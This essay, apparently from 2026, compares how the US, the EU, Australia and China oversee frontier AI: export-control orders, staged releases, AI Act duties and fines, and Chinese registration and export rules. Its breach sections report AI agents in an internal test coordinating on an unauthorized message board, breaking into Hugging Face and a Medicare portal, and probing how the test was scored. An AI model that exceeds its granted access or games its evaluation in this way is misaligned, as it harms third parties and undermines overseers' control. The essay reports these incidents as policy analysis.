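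### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company in private that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had never used such a letter to cut off all foreigners, though it has sent them fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains.

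Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation supports a restriction on Chinese users much better than one that also covers Canadians.

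It is also doubtful whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic makes no such release to its customers, because they send questions and get answers without seeing the weights or the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown notes that the BIS website still carries the agency's older advice that remote use of cloud software is not an export. That advice also weakens the November rule on rented chips.

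The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could use the answers for distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can, with much work, recover the source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat releasing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models entirely, including answers unrelated to such items. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

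No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it but dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic complied and negotiated. The export rules allow appeals against BIS's actions, and the version in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2008) sends them to the Under Secretary. If that route is open for this type of letter, Anthropic would have had to ask Kessler, the Under Secretary, to overrule his own boss. In a lawsuit, the government could have shown the judge classified evidence without letting the company see it, under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 756.3*. A developer losing revenue every day has good reason to settle before a judge can rule, so the government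 can use the power again without having had to defend it in court.

### The request over GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the administration asked for a staggered release. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later, the company gave about 20 customers access to it.

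Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. Altman told his staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. In his memo, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), he added that this was "not our preferred long term model". In public, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the customers' participation with the government, and it described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that, after technical testing and further talks, OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had not given a "green light", because OpenAI did not need one.

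The official was legally right, since nothing in the June order lets the government withhold permission. But Lutnick had shut down OpenAI's main competitor two weeks earlier. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This fits Streeck and Schmitter's account, in which firms cooperate because they expect something worse if they don't. The threat can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, though, since Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order.

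### The August process and the centre that tests models

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the voluntary process. On 4 August officials reviewed a draft in Washington with several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish it, so only the companies that took part would know the details. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the same basic design as the June order. Keeping the test questions secret can be justified, because a developer could otherwise train its model to do well or badly on them. It is harder to justify withholding from the public who decides, by when, and what happens after a worrying result.

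CAISI has the most experience with such tests. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards, and it examines models for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. By the time of the June order, every major American frontier developer had a voluntary agreement to give it access. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. Developers sometimes provide a version with weaker safeguards so that testers can also see capabilities that the usual safeguards would block.

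CAISI depends on others for its influence. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, and under the June order the NSA decides which models qualify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the NSA's tests may draw on CAISI's work. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for the tests or which of them should do the technical work. Anthropic has offered to place its technical staff alongside government evaluators and give the evaluators significant computing power. This would probably improve the tests, but it would also make the evaluators depend on the company whose model they were testing.

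In the Fable 5 case, the government's own testers had worked on the safeguards before the launch, but the finding that led to the order came from Amazon, which had close access to the model. Frontier developers and their cloud suppliers constantly examine one another's products, and any overseer would want to use what they find. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, so an overseer has to check such a report before acting on it.

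### Complaints about unpredictability

Developers objected more to how officials used the power to stop models than to the power itself. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process based on technical facts. Earlier that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power, to be used after a third-party assessment and with safeguards against political favouritism.

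The June order gave reason to worry about favouritism. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the company was still fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the idea that officials were interested only in Anthropic. Still, officials made a polite request to OpenAI before its launch, but threatened Anthropic with prosecution after its launch.

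Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, argues that the settlement made matters worse because it was a private bargain that left no published standard for the next case. She argues that customers will now have to plan for an American model suddenly becoming unavailable, perhaps by paying for a second supplier. Companies may also tell the government less about their models' weaknesses if doing so could lead to a recall. She proposes adapting the existing procedure for software flaws. Officials would disclose the jailbreak to the developer in confidence, give it a fixed time to repair the safeguards, and escalate only if the repair failed. Before restricting an American model, the government would also have to show that users could not get the same capability from a foreign model or one with published weights.

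Her last condition would have decided the Fable 5 case, if Anthropic's tests are right. It also exposes a weakness in the order as a deterrent. If Fable 5's safeguards were stronger than its competitors', as Anthropic claims, Lutnick's order resembled the false alarms in the game from the first section. It applied to the more careful firm, and other firms learned little about how to avoid a similar order.

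Anthropic has proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would receive four scores:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little skill and effort it requires
- how easily someone else could find it

According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique opened up only one type of task. The scale would give officials and developers a shared vocabulary. It does not yet include a threshold for taking a model off the market, and the companies drafting the scale would all prefer a high threshold.

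### A breach before release

All these measures take effect when a developer is about to release a model or has just done so, but incidents can happen earlier. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident, published in August.

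The OpenAI agents, which included an unreleased model, were taking an internal test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Anthropic had also reported, on 30 July, that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents.

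Controls on release would have come too late, because the model did its damage before release, while OpenAI was still testing its capabilities. The voluntary process might have helped a little, since it lets developers consult the government about models under development. An official who saw strong results in cyber tests could have asked how OpenAI kept its agents off the internet, but no official had the power to inspect those arrangements or stop the test. Under Lutnick's export theory, the government could have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from using the model, but this would not have stopped the agents, which did not need an employee's access to reach Hugging Face.

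### Two proposals for a power to stop models

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would impose daily penalties for noncompliance. Cost and revenue tests limit its scope. Because an unreleased model earns nothing, any revenue test would have to count the whole company's revenue for the power to cover cases like the July breach.

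Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need an order from a federal judge and have to meet set thresholds of harm. This would address most of the company's complaints about June, since officials would have to show their evidence to an independent judge. On the evidence Anthropic describes, a judge might well have refused to order the recall of Fable 5.

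Neither power could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and until then no official could have known which company to order to stop. A shutdown power would have become useful only after 20 July, to keep the same agents from attacking again. Homeland Security could then have acted faster than Commerce, which would first have had to persuade a judge. A threshold based on damage already done could also miss such a case, where the main cause for alarm is that a developer had lost control of its agents. A judge could fairly ask for proof of harm before taking a product away from millions of customers, but the government should need less evidence to pause an internal test, because the pause has little effect on outsiders.

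One way to combine speed with proof is to let an agency act first but make its orders expire. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a statutory review agency that could restrict a model only with an independently validated finding and a written decision open to court review. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Such deadlines would have put pressure on the government in June, when only Anthropic, and not the Commerce Department, was losing money with each day of delay. For a case like the July breach, the agency would also need developers to report serious incidents during internal tests within hours, and inspectors who could check how developers isolate their agents before the tests begin.

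## Conditions on market access in the European Union and Australia

The US government could make Anthropic switch off a model because Anthropic is an American company. Most governments have no such power over a frontier developer. The European Union has Mistral AI, in France, but most leading developers are American or Chinese, and Australia has none. The EU and Australia can still require developers to test their models, protect the models from theft and report accidents as a condition of selling to customers there. The EU's AI Act has imposed such duties since August 2025, and the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for similar ones.

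### One model under the AI Act

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models that the Act classes as having "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. These duties begin at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

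The developer in the first section has 10,000 chips, which reach 10^25 FLOP after 29 days and 10^26 after 289. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will. If the developer plans the 289-day run from the start, the notice is due by day 14, about halfway to the threshold. The Commission then knows about the model months before any customer can use it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, so it can cover capable models that developers have made cheaply by distillation.

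*Article 55*, reproduced on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, sets out the other main duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must also reduce the risks it finds. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

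Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, has said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts for testing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds no such requirement in the Act, and Article 55 does not mention outside testers. The expectation probably comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the Code must also send a report on a model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, before they put the model on the market. Article 55 does not require them to wait for the Office's approval.

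The developer must also protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it, even if those are in Texas. It must report serious incidents without undue delay, which under the Code means within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives an outer limit of 15 days, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

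It is unclear whether these duties would have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also states that a developer who puts its own AI system into service has placed the model built into it on the market. An exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk.

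A test of hacking ability is hard to describe as putting a system into service, so a court might overturn a fine over the unreleased model. However, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the agents ran on two models. If the other model was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion for unreleased models would not cover it.

### Orders and fines

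The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its powers as a sequence that starts with the AI Office demanding documents. If these are insufficient, or the scientific panel issues an alert, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the developer must give them access, including to source code. Finally, under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also make commitments offered by a developer binding in return for closing the case, but none of these powers allows it to halt a training run in America.

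The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower limit for developers that withhold information or access to a model, but the official text, as amended in July 2026, sets the same limit for this as for other breaches. The Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, protections Anthropic did not have when it received Lutnick's letter.

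For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum fine at over €9 billion. This implies a turnover of more than €300 billion, most of which has little to do with selling AI models. A specialist developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of at most €600 million. For one with a turnover of €400 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because that is higher than 3 per cent of its turnover (€12 million).

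For any company with an annual turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine equals only about 11 days' revenue. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, as in the first section's game, the expected loss is less than three days' revenue, and a developer might easily gain more than that by releasing a model a month before its competitors. The fine also depends on the previous year's turnover, so a company whose revenue has tripled since then would lose only 1 per cent of its current revenue. An order to withdraw the model from the European market would hurt a fast-growing developer much more than a fine.

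### Writing the rules with the developers

Article 55 leaves many details open, including what counts as adequate security, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills them in. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The safety chapter in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The drafting took nine months, and developers and other interested groups contributed.

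The Code resembles the bargain that Streeck and Schmitter describe, in which firms accept rules because they had a say in them. But the developers did not write the final text and do not police one another. No association can expel a member that breaks the Code, so the Commission must enforce it alone.

About 26 companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). According to TechInformed, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the other chapters as overreach, and no Chinese company was on the list. Whether or not they signed, all of these companies must obey the Act if they sell in Europe.

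A developer that signs the Code can rely on it to show compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, whereas one that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In an invitation to sign, the Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. It must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Christoph adds that non-signatories can expect more requests for information. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports the American government's objection that all this amounted to forcing American companies to sign.

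### The AI Office and its questions

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in an answer to the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit has about six people for each of the seven best-known developers that signed the safety chapter. Christoph cites a report by the policy organization Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

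The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter more than a few extra staff because often only a developer's employees know how it uses a model internally.

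The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about some other AI products, but a developer of general-purpose models risks a fine if it does not comply.

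One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, some developers had so far received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission.

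OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code and had briefed the Commission on their summer incidents before making them public, The Indian Express reported. The EU AI Office still sent both companies more questions on 6 November. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarizing a Euronews article. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If the five-day deadline starts when a developer learns of its model's role, OpenAI's would have started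 only after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. On 24 November the Commission was still gathering information, and by early December no order or fine against a frontier developer under these rules had become public. Four months is a short time for such a case. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year, as Christoph notes.

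Campaigners want the Commission to act faster. In an open letter, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others asked EU leaders to move from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and market removal. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked for staff who could check claims about compute and test results. The Commission has a political reason for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

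### Australia after the Medicare incident

White & Case's *Year in Review* (2025) reports that the Australian government abandoned plans for mandatory AI guardrails in favour of existing laws. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, the government reversed course a year later, in July 2026, and announced mandatory AI Standards and an Office of AI, with legislation expected in early 2027.

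An OpenAI agent then gave the plan a specific target. It got into an Australian government health website that included the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal, which belongs to the public health insurance system. Ministers called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. On 10 November they published the 18 recommendations of a review led by the prime minister's department, accepted them, and announced duties for frontier developers on the same day. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the plan, which compares with the European rules as follows:

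| | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force, with enforcement since August | Announced; no draft law or starting date |
| Scope | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia; no definition yet |
| Risks | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Identify and manage "serious risks", still undefined |
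| Evaluation | By the developer; the Commission can also evaluate | Developers must allow independent evaluation |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | "Rapidly"; no deadline yet |
| Security | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | Controls at every stage of development and deployment |
| Enforcer | The AI Office | A new regulator, working with the Australian AI Safety Institute |
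| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | "Significant"; no amount yet |

Developers would also have to publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards as the technology changes. The Australian plan names every stage of development, so it would cover internal tests more clearly than the European definition does. The independent evaluation could be its most demanding duty, but the government has not said how much of a model the evaluators would see. It also has not decided whether directors could be penalised personally. A parliamentary committee had recommended all six duties in a letter in October, and its full report was due by 30 November.

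The committee also wanted wider "limited use protections", which restrict how the authorities can use a company's voluntary disclosures against it. The November announcement does not mention them, although the government accepted the review's advice to explore something similar. Suppose a developer expects a fine of 5 if it reports an incident, and a 20 per cent chance of being found out if it doesn't. If the fine is the same either way, hiding the incident costs 1 on average. To make reporting worthwhile, the law must either cut the fine to below 1 for developers that report or raise it to above 25 for those that don't. The EU has only partly addressed this problem. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice.

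### Leave, delay or comply everywhere

A developer that dislikes the conditions can leave the market. Suppose it earns 20 per cent of its turnover in the EU and 2 per cent in Australia. The maximum European fine, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, would equal 15 per cent of its annual EU sales, which would be painful but no reason to leave. If Australia used the same formula, a single fine would equal a year and a half of Australian sales, and the developer might well prefer to leave. Australia therefore has less room to be strict by itself. It can keep developers by requiring much the same tests and reports as the EU, since a company that has already prepared them for European regulators can submit them in Australia at little extra cost.

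Companies more often delay a release than leave the market. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones until spring 2025, citing EU competition rules, and Meta declined in 2024 to license its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU. Both companies blamed regulation, but they also had an interest in making it look burdensome. Neither case concerned the duties for models with systemic risk. The largest American developers apart from Meta have since signed at least the safety chapter of the Code, which suggests they find those duties tolerable.

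Some of the duties are hard to confine to Europe. A developer trains a model once and stores the weights in a few places, so it can't protect them from theft for Europeans alone. If the tests it runs to comply with EU rules reveal a dangerous capability, it also knows about that capability in the model it sells in the United States. Filters and release dates, by contrast, can differ from country to country.

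There is some evidence that similar rules are spreading, but it is weak evidence of European influence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might shape expectations worldwide. CSIS later compared the chapter with American state laws and found the same core of published safety frameworks, risk assessment and risk reduction. However, leading developers had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared, and CSIS says governments and companies influenced one another. The EU also covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws, and nobody has shown that developers apply this wider coverage elsewhere.

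Europeans also stand to lose if a model is unavailable in their market. Lutnick's June order cut them off from Fable 5 without any decision by the EU, and before August the EU's cybersecurity agency depended on an offer from Anthropic for access to the company's Mythos model. If the Commission ordered a leading model off the market, European companies would lose a tool that their American competitors kept. The Commission would need strong evidence of danger to defend such an order, and it gets most of its evidence from the developers.

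Excluding a company from a market would not keep its agents out. The Medicare portal was reachable over the internet, so an agent could have entered it just as easily if OpenAI had had no Australian customers. The Australian review recommended considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct. These changes would not depend on the company's sales in Australia, though prosecutors might need American help to obtain evidence. Virkkunen has drawn a similar conclusion about cross-border incidents and is seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

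## China's mix of ministries, cities and industry alliances

Unlike Australia, China has frontier developers of its own. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the American security think tank CNAS, counts at least seven with formidable systems. Many bodies have a part in Chinese AI policy, and they want different things from the developers. This complicates oversight, even though *Red Lines* describes the Chinese Communist Party as collapsing the boundaries between the state, the military and private companies, which would let the Party simply tell a developer to stop.

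| Body | What it does | Hold over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registers chatbots and similar services; guides work on safety standards | Can keep a service from the Chinese public |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Writes industry standards; oversees CAICT, a research institute that tests models | Mostly persuasion |
| Ministry of Commerce | Controls technology exports, together with the science ministry | Registers transfers of models abroad and has proposed licences |
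| Cities and provinces | Pay for data centres, computing vouchers and start-ups | Money and computing power |
| State-backed laboratories | Do safety research and help write standards | Expertise |
| AI Industry Alliance | Collects voluntary promises; recruits companies for CAICT's tests | Reputation |

No single law puts one ministry, city or industry alliance in charge of overseeing frontier AI. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organization Concordia AI, reports that the government prefers to add AI provisions to existing laws, and that a recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for developers. The Cyberspace Administration has been slow to issue further binding rules. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the agency keeps its influence through TC260, a committee that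 writes many of the country's technical standards for AI.

### A chatbot's route to the public

Under rules issued in July 2023, a company that has trained a large model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot must register the service with the government. AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* compares the process to licensing and reports that 238 services registered in 2024, bringing the total to 302.

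The company first tests the model itself, following a document that TC260 published in February 2024. Staff check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, of which 96 per cent must be free of illegal or harmful content. They put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it ought not to answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set, which includes harmless questions about Chinese history and politics, so the company can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids those subjects. The company then sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which runs its own tests before Beijing makes the final decision.

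The document lists 31 risks, starting with threats to the political system and going on to discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from a human rights organization, cites a finding that political requirements have increasingly entered China's technical standards for generative AI. The 2024 document also told developers to pay attention to malicious code, biological weapons and models that deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test for any of these. Officials may be able to tolerate one politically awkward answer in ten, but the pass marks would not suit these other dangers, because someone trying to make a pathogen needs only one good answer.

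Registration also comes late because it applies only to services for the public, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without registering it. If a Chinese company's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, this process would have given officials no warning.

### Sending the weights abroad

If the Shenzhen company also wants to license its model abroad, it must now deal with the Ministry of Commerce. On 16 October 2026 that ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They allowed a month for comments, but the duty to register exports took effect immediately. Six days later a state-media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop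 its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

Under the draft, a developer needs an export licence for a model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP, and that the largest used about a fifth of that. Only four had more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion).

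The parameter threshold makes sense for developers that are short of computing power, because many of them build large models that use only a small part of the model for any given task, so training compute understates what the model can do. But ChinaTalk notes that a developer can choose to keep a model just under two trillion parameters. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to rush to release their largest models before the rules become final.

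One part of the draft concerns catastrophic risk. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the ministries' outright prohibitions would include exporting AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from the sandboxes meant to contain it, or copying itself. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry's stated reasons include preventing attacks on critical infrastructure and keeping AI under human control.

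However, these controls apply only to exports, so a company could still develop such a model and use it in China. Foreigners could apparently use it too, because the draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick took the opposite view in June, when he treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export. The Chinese definition avoids the legal doubts about his order, but it does little to keep a dangerous capability from foreign users.

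### Paying for computing power

Chinese governments steer computing power mostly with money, whereas the US government rations it by deciding who may buy chips. In February 2022 China's central government approved eight national computing hubs, partly so that data centres in western provinces, where electricity is cheaper, could process data from the crowded east. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion).

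Wu, in *Techno-Federalism*, a 2025 article in the Harvard National Security Journal, reports that Beijing wanted China to make 40 per cent of the chips it uses by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025, but that it made less than 20 per cent in 2023. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign ones. Such orders protect the market for companies like Huawei, but for now they leave developers with fewer of the best chips.

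Cities also run their own schemes. Several give start-ups computing vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting processors, and in February 2025 Shenzhen announced a fund of 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) for AI and robotics. Wu contrasts Shenzhen, which wants quick commercial products and foreign investment, with Beijing's city government, which puts more weight on public services, social stability and national security. Superiors set targets for local officials and reward them for meeting those targets, without checking how they did it. Many officials built data centres with little regard for demand, and much of that capacity is now underused.

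Yet almost every AI researcher Lawfare's contributors spoke to in China complained of too little advanced computing power. Both observations can be true, because a frontier training run needs thousands of good chips with fast connections between them, and spare capacity scattered over many provinces is probably of little use for that.

A city could use its subsidies for oversight by giving vouchers only to developers that pass a safety test. But a developer that disliked the test could take its business to a competing city, and the officials who required the test would have less growth to report. Only the central government could set such a condition for every city at once.

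### What the AI Industry Alliance promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to decide in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that few Chinese companies took part at first, although the organizers had approached several.

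In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance published its own commitments, signed by seventeen companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. According to the summary of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), signatories would set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their work, and support safety research. MLex (2025) found from an updated British government list that more Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments in the following months.

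There is little evidence that the signatories have kept their promises. The most direct evidence comes from CAICT, which invites companies to its safety evaluations through the Alliance. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's earlier results do not name the models. One exception is from July 2025, when CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It put one in its best category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk. The other two presumably did worse. According to AI Safety in China, a CAICT report from November 2025 treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority and found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse.

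Frontier risks have since become a higher priority. According to AI Safety in China (2026), CAICT added them in February 2026 to its benchmark, which had previously covered harmful content, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and safety in particular applications. On 31 March a new TC260 working group on AI safety met for the first time. Its chairman is Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and his deputies include officials from CAICT and a research institute of the police ministry. Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks.

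TC260 also helps publish the AI Safety Governance Framework. The second version, from 2025, sorts AI risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The framework isn't binding, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks it may indicate what future standards and regulations will contain. A third version appeared in September 2026, and that month's AI Safety in China briefings reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI's possible use in biology. Older concerns remain. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), which described another state-led project in July, gave data leaks and made-up answers as examples.

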